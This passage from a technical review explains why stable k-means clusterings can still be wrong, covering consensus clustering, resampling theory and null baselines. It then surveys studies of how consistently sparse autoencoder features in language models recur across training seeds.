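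The area also grows with the number of clusters, whether or not they are stable. For clusters of equal size it is about $1-1/k$, or 0.50, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80 for two to five clusters. The growth therefore levels off even if the data have no preferred number of clusters. The shape of the curve, or the share of entries with intermediate values, such as those between 0.1 and 0.9, is a better guide to stability.

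The matrix contains more information than the curve. *Stability analysis in K-means clustering* (2008) builds a similar matrix from the different local optima of k-means, instead of keeping only the best run. For the four-cluster galaxy solutions, such a matrix would have entries of about 0.4 or 0.6 for pairs of galaxies that are together in one solution and apart in the other. These entries would show which galaxies the two solutions group differently.

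Henelius and colleagues fill the same kind of matrix from bootstrap samples to find the reliable part of each cluster. Within each original cluster, they look for the largest set of items in which every pair is clustered together in at least a chosen share of the samples, such as 90%. They call this set the core cluster and the remaining items weak points, which typically lie on the border between clusters. The two items with an entry of 0.75 could not both belong to a core at the 90% level. If the core is much smaller than the original cluster, most of the cluster's membership depends on the run.

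## Why a stable clustering can still be wrong

*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) shows that resampling can fail to identify the right number of clusters, even with unlimited data and an algorithm that always finds the best value of its objective. Under those conditions, a clustering is stable if the objective has a single best solution, which can happen even when the number of clusters is wrong.

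### One cloud and three clusters

Suppose data points evenly fill a rectangle four units long and one unit wide. The data contain no clusters, but k-means with $K=2$ still has a clear best solution, which cuts the rectangle into two 2-by-1 halves. This cut lowers the average squared distance from the points to their centre from 1.42 to 0.42, whereas a lengthwise cut lowers it only to 1.35. Every large sample gives nearly the same cut, so the two halves look like stable clusters.

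Ben-David and colleagues use the one-dimensional version of this example. If the points are spread evenly along a line, k-means has exactly one best solution for every $K$, which divides the line into $K$ equal segments. Every number of clusters is therefore stable in large samples. For $K=2$, we can calculate that the clusterings from two samples of 100 points differ on roughly 3% of the line, and those from two samples of 10,000 points on about 0.3%.

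If the data form three equal, round clusters at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 10, k-means with $K=2$ has to merge two of them. Merging any pair adds about 16.7 to the average squared distance between a point and its centre, because the shared centre lies halfway between the merged clusters, 5 units from each. Random variation in the sample therefore decides which pair merges. Von Luxburg explains that two samples lead to different solutions with probability 2/3, and that collecting more data does not help.

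Here the instability correctly indicates that two is the wrong number of clusters, but it occurs only because the triangle is symmetric. If one pair of clusters is 9.8 units apart instead of 10, merging that pair adds only 16.0, and k-means will merge it in every sufficiently large sample. The two-cluster result is then stable, even though there are still three clusters.

A clustering can also be stable when $K$ is too large. In another example from Ben-David and colleagues, half of the points are spread evenly between 0 and 4 and half between 12 and 16. With $K=3$, splitting the left group and splitting the right group are equally good, so the result is unstable. If the right group is even slightly larger, splitting it is the single best solution, and the result becomes stable.

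How much data this takes depends on the difference in size. If one group holds 51% of the points, a rough calculation suggests that two samples of 100 points split different groups about half the time. With 10,000 points this happens about 17% of the time, and with 100,000 almost never. An analyst with more data would therefore find the wrong number of clusters more convincing.

### Why a single best solution is enough

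Ben-David and colleagues define instability as the expected distance between the clusterings of two independent samples $S$ and $S'$ of size $n$:

$$\mathrm{Instab}(K,n)=\mathbb{E}\big[d(A_K(S),A_K(S'))\big]$$

Here $A_K$ is the algorithm, and $d$ can be the probability that two random points are together in one clustering and apart in the other. They prove that the instability approaches zero as $n$ grows if there is a unique best clustering $C^*$ for the whole distribution. The proof has three steps:

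1. Choose a small distance $\eta$. Because $C^*$ is the only best solution, there is a margin $\varepsilon$ such that every clustering whose cost is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is within $\eta$ of $C^*$.
2. With enough data, the algorithm returns a clustering within this margin with a probability of at least $1-\delta$.
3. Two such clusterings are both within $\eta$ of $C^*$, so they are within $2\eta$ of each other. Including the cases in which the algorithm misses the margin, the instability is at most $2(\eta+\delta)$, and both terms can be as small as desired.

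The proof does not use the true number of clusters. It applies to any algorithm that minimises an objective and approaches the true minimum as the amount of data grows. Ben-David and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that the algorithm is unstable if a symmetry of the data turns each best solution into a different one. They conjectured that the algorithm is unstable whenever there are several best solutions. *Stability of K-Means Clustering* (2007) settles the main question they left open, showing that for distributions on finitely many points, the stability of k-means depends only on the number of best solutions.

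Real data are rarely perfectly symmetric, so the theorem implies that an ideal k-means would be stable for almost any $K$ if the sample were large enough. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that stability is the wrong tool for choosing the number of clusters and that the cases where it works are exceptions.

### Differences that remain in large samples

Shamir and Tishby (2007), in *Cluster Stability for Finite Samples*, offer an explanation for why other researchers had found stability useful in practice. Even if the instability approaches zero for every $K$ as the sample grows, it may be much smaller for some values of $K$ than for others at any given sample size.

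The random error in the cluster centres shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so multiplying the instability by $\sqrt n$ cancels the effect of the sample size. In the example of the line, the share of points that change sides is about 3% with 100 points and 0.3% with 10,000, but the scaled value is about 0.3 in both cases. In *Model Selection and Stability in k-means Clustering* (2008), Shamir and Tishby derive the limit of the scaled instability for general data. Von Luxburg gives a simplified form:

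$$\sqrt n\;\mathrm{Instab}(K,n)\;\to\;\sum_{i<j}\int_{B_{ij}}\frac{V_{ij}}{\lVert c_i-c_j\rVert}\,p(x)\,dx$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is the boundary between clusters $i$ and $j$, $p$ is the density of the data, $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the centres, and $V_{ij}$ describes how much the boundary fluctuates from sample to sample. The limit is large when boundaries run through dense regions, because a small shift then moves many points to another cluster. Boundaries between well-separated clusters run through nearly empty regions, so they contribute little to the limit.

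The 2007 paper works this out for three bell-shaped (Gaussian) groups on a line. They have a standard deviation of 1 and lie at equal distances $\mu$, and the first contains two thirds of the data. For $\mu=8$, the bounds in the paper give the following values, apart from terms that vanish in large samples:

| Number of clusters | Instability multiplied by $\sqrt n$ |
|---|---|
| 2 | At least 0.019 |
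| 3 | At most 0.0004 |
| 4 | At least 0.4 |

The correct number of clusters is at least 50 times as stable as two clusters and about 1,000 times as stable as four. In simulations with 32 to about four million points, these ratios stayed roughly constant, and larger samples did not make the method fail more often.

The general result applies when the algorithm finds the best solution, each $K$ under comparison has only one, and the density is continuous, bounded and without heavy tails. The differences in stability between values of $K$ must also be large enough to detect. If one $K$ is 100 times as stable as another and a researcher estimates each instability from a single pair of samples, the bound still allows a 14% chance of ranking them wrongly in large samples.

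Shamir and Tishby also stress that their theorem is about finding the most stable number of clusters, which need not be a good one. When they simulated three separate groups, one of them further away than the other two, two clusters were the most stable. Data with no clusters also have a most stable number. Von Luxburg shows that for points spread evenly over a square, instability rises with $K$, so choosing the lowest value would favour two clusters. (She counts the points that change cluster. Scores that count pairs tend to fall with $K$ instead, as Haslbeck and Wulff found.)

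No fixed sample size is large enough for every dataset. For any given size, Shamir and Tishby construct data for which three clusters are stable in the limit, but the clusterings of two samples of some larger size still have at least a one-in-three chance of disagreeing on more than a quarter of all pairs of points. Instability can also be low when a boundary runs through a dense region. In Ben-David and von Luxburg's (2008) examples of this, the centres vary parallel to the boundary, so the boundary hardly moves.

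### Random starts and too many clusters

The results so far assume an algorithm that always finds the best solution, but in practice k-means can stop at a local optimum. Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg (2009), in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*, show that these local optima can make stability more informative. If the clusters are well separated and each contains at least one starting centre, the centres tend to stay in the clusters where they started. With the right number of centres, each cluster has one and every run gives the same result, but with an extra centre the result depends on which cluster receives it.

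They prove this for two Gaussian groups on a line, assuming unlimited data so that only the starting centres vary. In their numerical examples, the smaller group has 20% of the data:

- With two centres, the means are 7 standard deviations apart. If each centre starts within 2.5 standard deviations of a different mean, it stays within that range, so the result is stable.
- With three centres, the means are 14.5 standard deviations apart. If the third centre is equally likely to start in either group, half of the runs split one group and half split the other.

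The starting centres have to cover all the clusters, and picking data points at random often misses some. Bubeck and colleagues analyse a better method, which picks more centres than necessary, runs one step of k-means, discards centres with few points, and chooses widely spaced ones from the rest.

They also ran simulations with 100 points in four or ten clusters. When the four clusters were equally large, stability gave the right number of clusters whether they varied the starting centres, the sample or both. With unequal clusters, or with ten clusters in ten dimensions, it gave the right number only when the starting centres varied. Resampling with fixed starting centres is therefore a weaker check.

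Von Luxburg, who co-wrote the 2006 paper, later described its pessimistic result as largely an artefact of assuming a perfect algorithm. She gives an example with three groups, at (−5, −7), (−5, 7) and (5, 7). If the group at (5, 7) contains 60% of the data and the others 20% each, merging the two upper groups adds 15 to the average squared distance, while merging the two left groups adds 19.6. With $K=2$ and a large sample, an ideal k-means would always merge the upper two, but the real algorithm sometimes merges the left two. When the three groups are equally large, the real algorithm nearly always merges the upper two. A clustering with too few clusters can therefore be stable or unstable, depending on the group sizes.

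Random starts do not help with the evenly filled line. If the current boundary is at position $b$ on a line from 0 to 1, the new centres are $b/2$ and $(1+b)/2$, and the new boundary lies halfway between them:

$$b_{\text{new}}=\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac b2+\tfrac{1+b}{2}\Big)=\tfrac b2+\tfrac14$$

Each step halves the boundary's distance from the middle. A boundary at 0.9 moves to 0.7, then 0.6, then 0.55, and any other starting point also converges to the middle. The analysis by Bubeck and colleagues does not cover this case because it assumes that separate clusters exist.

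### Consensus clustering on data without clusters

Gene-expression data can resemble the long rectangle because many genes are active together. If two genes are strongly correlated, the samples form an elongated cloud, and a clustering algorithm may cut it in nearly the same place every time.

In a 2014 simulation study, researchers tested whether consensus clustering would find clusters in data that had none. They arranged about 300 points in a slightly irregular grid with a round outline and ran k-means on 250 subsamples, each with 80% of the points. The consensus matrices showed clear blocks for two, three and four clusters. On a square grid of 100 points, four clusters looked the most stable, probably because each corner anchored one of them.

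The researchers then made more realistic data from a study of glioblastoma, a brain cancer, in which consensus clustering had led to a report of four subtypes. The original data covered 202 tumours and 1,740 genes. They generated each artificial dataset as follows:

1. Compute the principal components of the real data, along with each tumour's score on each component.
2. Replace the scores on each component with random draws from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. This removes any clusters of tumours.
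3. Combine the random scores with the original components, which preserves the correlations between genes.

They repeated this 50 times and examined one representative dataset closely. It gave stable clusters for $K=2$, 3 and 4, and with four clusters the blocks were as crisp as those in the real data. The crisp consensus matrix was therefore no evidence for the glioblastoma subtypes. The subtypes could still be real, since two other measures showed more structure in the real data than in the artificial data.

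A common way of confirming subtypes in a second dataset can also "confirm" clusters that do not exist. The researchers selected the 210 genes that best distinguished each of the four false clusters, 551 different genes in all. They then divided each of nine other artificial datasets into four clusters and looked at the activity of these genes. A similar pattern of four blocks appeared in all nine, because the selected genes were correlated in every dataset.

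Choosing the $K$ at which the area under the consensus curve stops growing much did no better. In four test datasets with one, two, three and four true clusters respectively, this rule selected $K = 4$ every time.

The remedy is to compute the same stability score on null data that have the same correlations but no clusters, and to accept clusters only if the real data score clearly better. If the null data had no correlations, they would form a rounder cloud, and the real data could score better just because their cloud is elongated. Even a clear difference shows only that the data differ from this particular null, since a skewed or curved cloud without clusters might also produce one.

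The researchers recommended choosing $K$ by the share of pairs with intermediate consensus values, which identified the right number of clusters in most of their simulations with two to six clusters. But this score also needs a null baseline because, according to the documentation of Bioconductor's M3C package, it favours larger $K$. M3C therefore generates null data for each $K$ and tests the real data against them.

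### What a bootstrap check can establish

A bootstrap check measures how much a clustering depends on which of the observed points are in the sample. If the clusters change greatly between bootstrap samples, the data do not determine them at that $K$, and a researcher should not present one version as a discovery. There may still be clusters at another $K$, as with the three symmetric clusters. If the clusters hardly change, they probably don't depend on a few unusual points, but they could still be divisions of a continuous distribution. Repeatability didn't guarantee correctness for topic models either, since LDA runs usually agreed more closely with each other than with the true topics.

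The theory also assumes fresh samples from the population, but in practice, as Haslbeck and Wulff note, researchers have to use bootstrap samples from a single dataset instead. This can exaggerate stability. With the two equal groups between 0 and 4 and between 12 and 16, and again with $K=3$, a fresh sample leads to the same split as the original sample half of the time. For large samples, a rough calculation suggests that a bootstrap sample does so about three quarters of the time on average, because it retains the chance variation that favoured one split in the original.

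Bootstrap samples also inherit any bias in how researchers collected the data. Suppose two laboratories each processed half of the tumours in a study, and one laboratory's equipment gives higher readings for many genes. K-means with $K=2$ may then separate the tumours by laboratory. Nearly every bootstrap sample will contain many tumours from both laboratories, and clustering it will reproduce the division, so both clusters will score as highly stable. To discover the error, researchers would have to compare the clusters with the laboratory records or have a single laboratory reprocess all the tumours.

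## Sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds

Estimates of how many features two SAEs share vary widely, partly because researchers train and compare SAEs in different ways. The best-known estimates come from Paulo and Belrose, who trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of Pythia-160M's sixth feedforward block, a part of the language model that processes each token separately. They used 8 billion tokens of the model's training text. As in their experiment on Llama 3 8B, the runs differed only in their starting weights.

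Under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, which requires a match in both encoder and decoder at a cosine similarity of 0.7, two runs shared 42% of their features. The 30% share on Llama came from larger SAEs, with about 131,000 features. Both figures appeared in a 2025 preprint and are unchanged in the ICLR 2026 version.

They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M and compared all 36 pairs. About 35% of the features in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight ($0.58^8\approx0.013$), so features must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. As they added runs, the share of features that appeared in only one run fell more and more slowly, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Some features might therefore never recur, although nine runs are few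 for such an extrapolation.

Features that recurred in more runs had better descriptions on average, but some features without a counterpart also had good ones. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. From this description alone, a language model correctly judged whether the feature was active in 86.5% of examples, compared with 50% for guessing. The feature it was paired with in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and was described as responding to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked such examples for their contrast, so they don't indicate how common these features are, but they do show that a single run can miss a feature that makes sense to a human reader.

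### Higher agreement in other experiments

Song and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion using the same language model. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) after layer 8. With 500 million tokens and three seeds, their best TopK SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 between matched decoder directions. For Gemma-2-2B, with two seeds and 65,536 features, the average was 0.79.

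These results conflict less with those of Paulo and Belrose than they appear to, because 0.82 is an average similarity and 42% is a share of features. In one comparison by Song and colleagues, 83% of matched pairs had a decoder cosine above 0.58. The share would be lower at a threshold of 0.7, and lower still if the encoders also had to match. They also tried six values of $k$, from 20 to 640, and reported the one with the highest agreement, which was 20 on Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose found that a smaller $k$ and a smaller dictionary both increase the overlap. The 0.82 figure is therefore closer to the best that a TopK SAE can achieve on this model than to what arbitrary settings would give.

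Song and colleagues also used artificial data to examine what happens when an SAE has the wrong number of features:

| SAE capacity | True features | SAE features | Similarity to true features | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Matching | 16 | 16 | 0.97 | About the same |
| Too large | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

The scores are average cosines under one-to-one matching. The rows differ in more than capacity, so small differences between them mean little.

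When the SAE is too large, several of its features can resemble the same true feature, and each run can produce a different set of near-duplicates. Part of the gap between 0.95 and 0.77 comes from the scoring. The similarity to the true features (0.95) averages only the 80 best pairs, but the similarity between runs (0.77) includes all 160 features. Differences in surplus features can therefore lower the similarity between two runs even if both have found every true feature.

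When the SAE is too small, it cannot represent every true feature, and runs can differ in which ones they keep or combine. The score of 0.75 probably overstates how much the SAE recovered. In a nearly identical test with 20-dimensional data, the score was 0.74, but a rough calculation suggests that random directions would score about 0.67. With 800 true directions in 20 dimensions, a random direction is usually close to one of them.

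An SAE trained on language may be too large for some subjects and too small for others. Song and colleagues simulated this with ten groups of 80 true features, making the second group half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. When they trained an SAE with only 80 features, a group that was twice as common received about 2.5 times as many SAE features, and the SAE recovered the common groups better than the rare ones.

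### Recurrence probabilities from 96 runs

Two runs can show whether a feature recurred once, but not how likely it is to recur again. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, $k=64$ and one billion tokens in the same order. They chose one run as the anchor and searched the other $N=95$ for a counterpart to each of its features:

$$\hat p_i=\frac1N\sum_{s=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j\cos\big(e_i^{(0)},e_j^{(s)}\big)\ge0.7\Big\}$$

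Here $e_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ in the anchor run, $e_j^{(s)}$ is a direction in run $s$, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A feature with a counterpart in 57 of the 95 runs has an estimated recurrence probability of 0.6. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.05, but it would be about 0.17 with only eight other runs, as in the experiment by Paulo and Belrose.

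Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its estimated probability of having a counterpart in another run is at least 0.95, and unstable if that probability is at most 0.05. With 95 comparisons, a stable feature has a counterpart in at least 91 runs and an unstable one in at most four. The average probability was about 0.75, but many features recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

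They also compared several types of SAE on the same layer. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so the number of active features can vary between inputs. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of $k$, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
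|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
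| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

For the TopK SAE with 64 active features, 38% of features are neither stable nor unstable, so a simple division into features that recur and features that don't would leave them out. If the average probability of 0.75 applies to this SAE too, these features must have an average probability of about 0.6.

Longer training reduced the instability but did not remove it. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off near 8%, while the share of stable features kept rising, but more and more slowly.

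In GPT-2, the share of unstable features also depended on the layer, falling from 21.9% at layer 4 to 8.0% at layer 7 and 3.1% at layer 10. In Gemma-2-2B, it was below 5% at all three layers tested. The 8.0% for layer 7 of GPT-2 and the 9.8% in the table seem to come from the same settings, so differences of one or two percentage points are too small to interpret.

### Whether TopK or ReLU SAEs are more stable

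In the table above, ReLU SAEs are the most stable type. Paulo and Belrose also found that they share more features than TopK SAEs with similar sparsity. Song and colleagues found the opposite. These are their average cosines for four of the seven types they tested:

| SAE type | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU | 0.47 | 0.57 |

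Inactive features probably explain much of the conflict. The average covers every feature in the dictionary, including those that are never or almost never active, and training does little to align these. Song and colleagues report that their ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on Pythia-160M had more inactive features than their TopK SAEs. If half of a dictionary's features were inactive and had cosines of 0.1, and the active half had cosines of 0.85, the average would be 0.475, about the same as the ReLU score. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that pushes inactive features to become active, so their ReLU SAEs may have had fewer inactive features.

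Leaving out inactive features can also be misleading. Jedryszek and Crook trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, and a penalty on large weights raised the strictly shared portion of the active features from under 2% to about 35%. For $k=40$, however, the penalty also reduced the number of active features from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared features grew much less than their percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600.

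Song and colleagues also tuned each SAE type separately, choosing the setting with the highest agreement without requiring equal sparsity. On Pythia-160M, the chosen ReLU penalty was the strongest of the six they tried, so a stronger one might have given better agreement. On Gemma-2-2B, they chose a penalty of 0.03 for the ReLU SAE and $k=80$ for the TopK SAE. Ghosh and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on the same layer with the same software, and found about 1,290 active features per token with a penalty of 0.012 and 914 with 0.015. A penalty of 0.03 would leave fewer, but probably still several times the TopK SAE's 80.

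ReLU SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, but this probably does not fully explain why their features are more stable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' results, a ReLU SAE with 91 active features and a TopK SAE with 32 explain nearly the same share of the variance (85.6% and 86.2%), yet 76% of the ReLU features are stable compared with 62% of the TopK features. Because the ReLU SAE uses almost three times as many active features, researchers who want a sparse and accurate SAE may still prefer TopK.

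Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK SAEs vary more because a small change in the weights can abruptly replace one active feature with another. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, identify another cause. In the middle layers of many language models, a few extremely large activations put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along a single direction $v$. An SAE can reconstruct $v$ with one feature that points along it and has activation 1, or with two features that point 60 degrees to either side of it and each have activation 1, because their sum is exactly $v$.

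The TopK objective has the same value for both solutions as long as each uses at most $k$ features, so different runs can reconstruct $v$ from different features. In a ReLU SAE, the penalty is lower for the single feature, because its total activation is 1, while the pair's is 2.

To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan added a penalty on total activation to TopK SAEs for GPT-2. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when each was removed, and checked whether the top 50 had counterparts in other runs. The penalty raised the share with a counterpart from 6.4% to 94.9%, while changing the number of active features and the reconstruction error by less than 1%. Across eight models, the share was between 95% and 100% for ReLU SAEs but between 5.5% and 90% for TopK SAEs. The share for TopK SAEs was highest on the two Gemma models, where $v$ accounted for the least variance.

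This mechanism cannot explain most of the instability in a TopK dictionary. The features that jointly reconstruct $v$ are only about 1% of the active features. When Delisle and Tan removed $v$ from the SAEs' input, still only 44% to 68% of all features had a counterpart. But the penalty may also resolve similar ambiguities elsewhere. For the top 50 features on GPT-2, it raised the average cosine between matched directions from 0.165 to 0.831 even after they subtracted the part along $v$.

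### What predicts whether a feature recurs

The amount of training data has a large effect. In the data-budget experiments of Ghosh and colleagues, the share of features that strictly matched the 500-million-token reference rose for both types of SAE:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK, 16,384 features | ReLU, 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

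These percentages may not measure the effect of data alone. The paper reports that every run used each activation once, with the same batch size and number of training steps, but this is impossible when the amounts of data differ so much. If the smaller runs took fewer steps, part of the improvement could come from longer training. The runs also probably shared their starting weights, so some features may match because they changed little during training.

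In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend across seeds. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each value of $k$. They called a feature stable if it had a counterpart in both other runs and unstable if it had one in neither. With $k=64$, 15% of the features in these two groups were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after one billion.

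Sparser SAEs are usually more stable. After one billion tokens, 64% of all features were stable for $k=64$, 56% for $k=128$ and only 3.4% for $k=256$. At $k=256$, 69% of features were never active, but only about 16% of those active at least 100 times in the test data were stable. The activations have 512 dimensions, so 256 is the largest $k$ to which Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem could apply. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same trend over a smaller range, with the share of unstable features rising from 5.3% at $k=32$ to 11.8% at $k=80$.

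A very small $k$ is not necessarily better. For Gemma-2-2B, Song and colleagues tried $k=20$, 40 and 80, and got the highest agreement between runs with 80. In a test on artificial data with eight active features per sample, they recovered the true features best with $k=8$, and a smaller $k$ hurt recovery more than a larger one. They warn that when $k$ is too small, runs may agree on the same incomplete set of features.

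The training recipe can matter more than $k$. Jedryszek and Crook used the same layer of Pythia-70M as Lim and colleagues, with $k$ from 40 to 320. Without their weight penalty, fewer than 10% of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Their dictionaries were twice as wide as Lim and colleagues' and other settings differed, so it is unclear what caused the large gap between the two studies' results.

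How often a feature is active predicts its stability across seeds less well than the gap between the rarest and most frequent features suggests. In a TopK SAE, Song and colleagues found average cosines of 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most frequent, but these groups contained only 127 and 33 features. The other 99% of features were in three middle groups, with average cosines of 0.74, 0.84 and 0.89. Features in the rarest group were active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, or fewer than about 1,200 times in the whole training run.

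Paulo and Belrose found a less regular relationship between how often a feature is active and whether it recurs across seeds. The most frequently active features had counterparts in all eight other runs and the rarest had none, but many features without a counterpart were active more often than the typical feature found in every run.

Lim and colleagues compared frequency with five other statistics available from a single run. They scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing would score 0.5. Frequency scored 0.610. The best single predictor was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, which scored 0.816. All six statistics together scored 0.869. These scores would probably be lower for the whole dictionary,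 because they left out features that recurred in only one of the two other runs.

Features in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave more freedom to rotate the features. Crowding might also have helped simply by placing more directions nearby, which makes an accidental match more likely. Two checks count against this:

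- They rotated the other run's dictionary at random, which preserves the distances between its directions but destroys any real correspondence. Crowding then predicted the closest matches no better than guessing.
- They compared the activations of matched features on the same text. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The correlation was even higher in the most crowded tenth of features (0.95) than in the most isolated tenth (0.87).

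Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions represent important concepts for which every run learns many features, while isolated features may arise by chance from the starting weights. A feature that training has barely moved from its random start would tend to be both isolated and unmatched. The result doesn't contradict the finding that surplus features reduce agreement, because near-duplicates were rare in these SAEs and the crowded features were related but distinct.

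The predictor can save researchers from training several SAEs on every model. When Lim and colleagues fitted it on Pythia-70M and applied it to Pythia-410M, it scored 0.819, almost as high as a predictor fitted on Pythia-410M itself (0.831). On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, until they rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's range, which raised the score to 0.772. It also transferred poorly between stages of training, scoring 0.697 when they fitted it after 50 million tokens and applied it after one billion.

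Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all used the same data order for every seed. Lim and colleagues think this probably makes features easier to match, so two groups working independently might find less agreement. Sharing the starting weights can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Other researchers had matched features between adjacent layers in this collection, but Paulo and Belrose believe this success probably depended on the shared seed.

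## What the non-recurring features respond to and do

A feature that does not come back in other runs may be noise, a real but rare pattern, or one piece of a region of activation space that every run finds but divides differently. If it is noise, removing it should do no harm. If it is a rare pattern, it should have a clear meaning, like the feature for US Supreme Court citations that Paulo and Belrose found in only one of two runs. If runs divide the same region differently, individual features will not match across runs, but each run's features should together cover the same directions.

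### Triggers and effects of unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for these signs in their 96 TopK SAEs for GPT-2 by comparing unstable features, found in at most 5% of the other runs, with stable ones, found in at least 95%.

Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. To allow for this difference, the researchers zeroed the activations of either $N$ random stable features or $4N$ random unstable ones. They measured how much variance the rest of the SAE explained, then put its reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the next token. Removing the unstable features changed both results only slightly, while removing a quarter as many stable features did much more damage.

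Rarity alone cannot explain this, because the $4N$ unstable features together produce about 1.6 times as many activations as the $N$ stable ones (4 × 0.18 = 0.72, compared with 0.44). Activation strength probably explains part of the difference, since very high activations were more common among stable features. The test also averages over all tokens, so it could miss an unstable feature that matters a lot in a few contexts.

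Features that recur less often can still be useful. In another experiment, the researchers initialized an SAE with features that each recurred in at least about 30% of runs, then trained it briefly. Some of these features changed into ones that recurred less often, presumably because this improved reconstruction.

To find out what the features respond to, Gerasimov and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-32B describe them. They kept the descriptions that predicted a feature's activity with more than 70% accuracy and counted certain words in them:

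| Word in the description | Recurs in under 5% of runs | 5–10% | 90–95% | 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.6% | 6.0% |

Typical unstable features responded to punctuation or to word fragments, such as "Tro" at the start of a word. Typical stable ones responded to reflexive pronouns or to phrases that express purpose, such as "so as to". The difference was clear enough for GPT-5 to sort 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

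A feature for a word fragment is not necessarily unstable, however. "Substring" appears in the descriptions of about 740 of the 6,547 stable features in the table and about 400 of the 1,020 unstable ones. The contrast is also strongest at the lowest recurrence rates. Features that recur in 5–10% of runs already have noticeably different descriptions from those that recur in fewer.

Some unstable features seem to combine fragments that have little in common. Qwen described one as responding to partial words with double letters in the middle, but its examples included "Phys", "feat" and "Coleman", which have none. A dictionary too small to give every fragment its own feature might have to group them, and each run could group them differently. The dictionary's limited size and the different ways of dividing a region would then be parts of the same explanation.

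### A region that recurs without its features

If runs divide the same region differently, their unstable features should point into the same part of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues first measured how many dimensions these features occupy. They put the decoder directions of a group of features into a matrix, computed its singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure how far the directions extend along each of a set of perpendicular axes, and calculated the effective rank:

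$$\mathrm{ER}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

Effective rank measures how many dimensions a set of directions spreads across. If the directions extend equally along 100 axes and not at all along the others, it is 100. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions. In groups of equal size, the unstable features had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, depending on the cutoff, and the stable ones about 620. A rough calculation also gives about 620 for 768 random directions. The unstable features are therefore concentrated in fewer dimensions than random directions, so they can't all be leftovers of the starting weights.

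The researchers then found that the $r$ main axes of the unstable features in one run accounted for another run's unstable features nearly as well as that run's own main axes did. Some of this overlap is inevitable, since even 384 random axes would account for half of any set of directions.

The researchers found stronger evidence by training a simple classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions in one run, then applying it to another. It did almost as well on the second run, with an F1 score of about 0.7. F1 combines the share of flagged features that are unstable with the share of unstable features that the classifier flags. If 10% of features are unstable, flagging every feature would score only 0.18. Unstable features therefore tend to lie in the same part of the space in every run, even though individual features do not match across runs.

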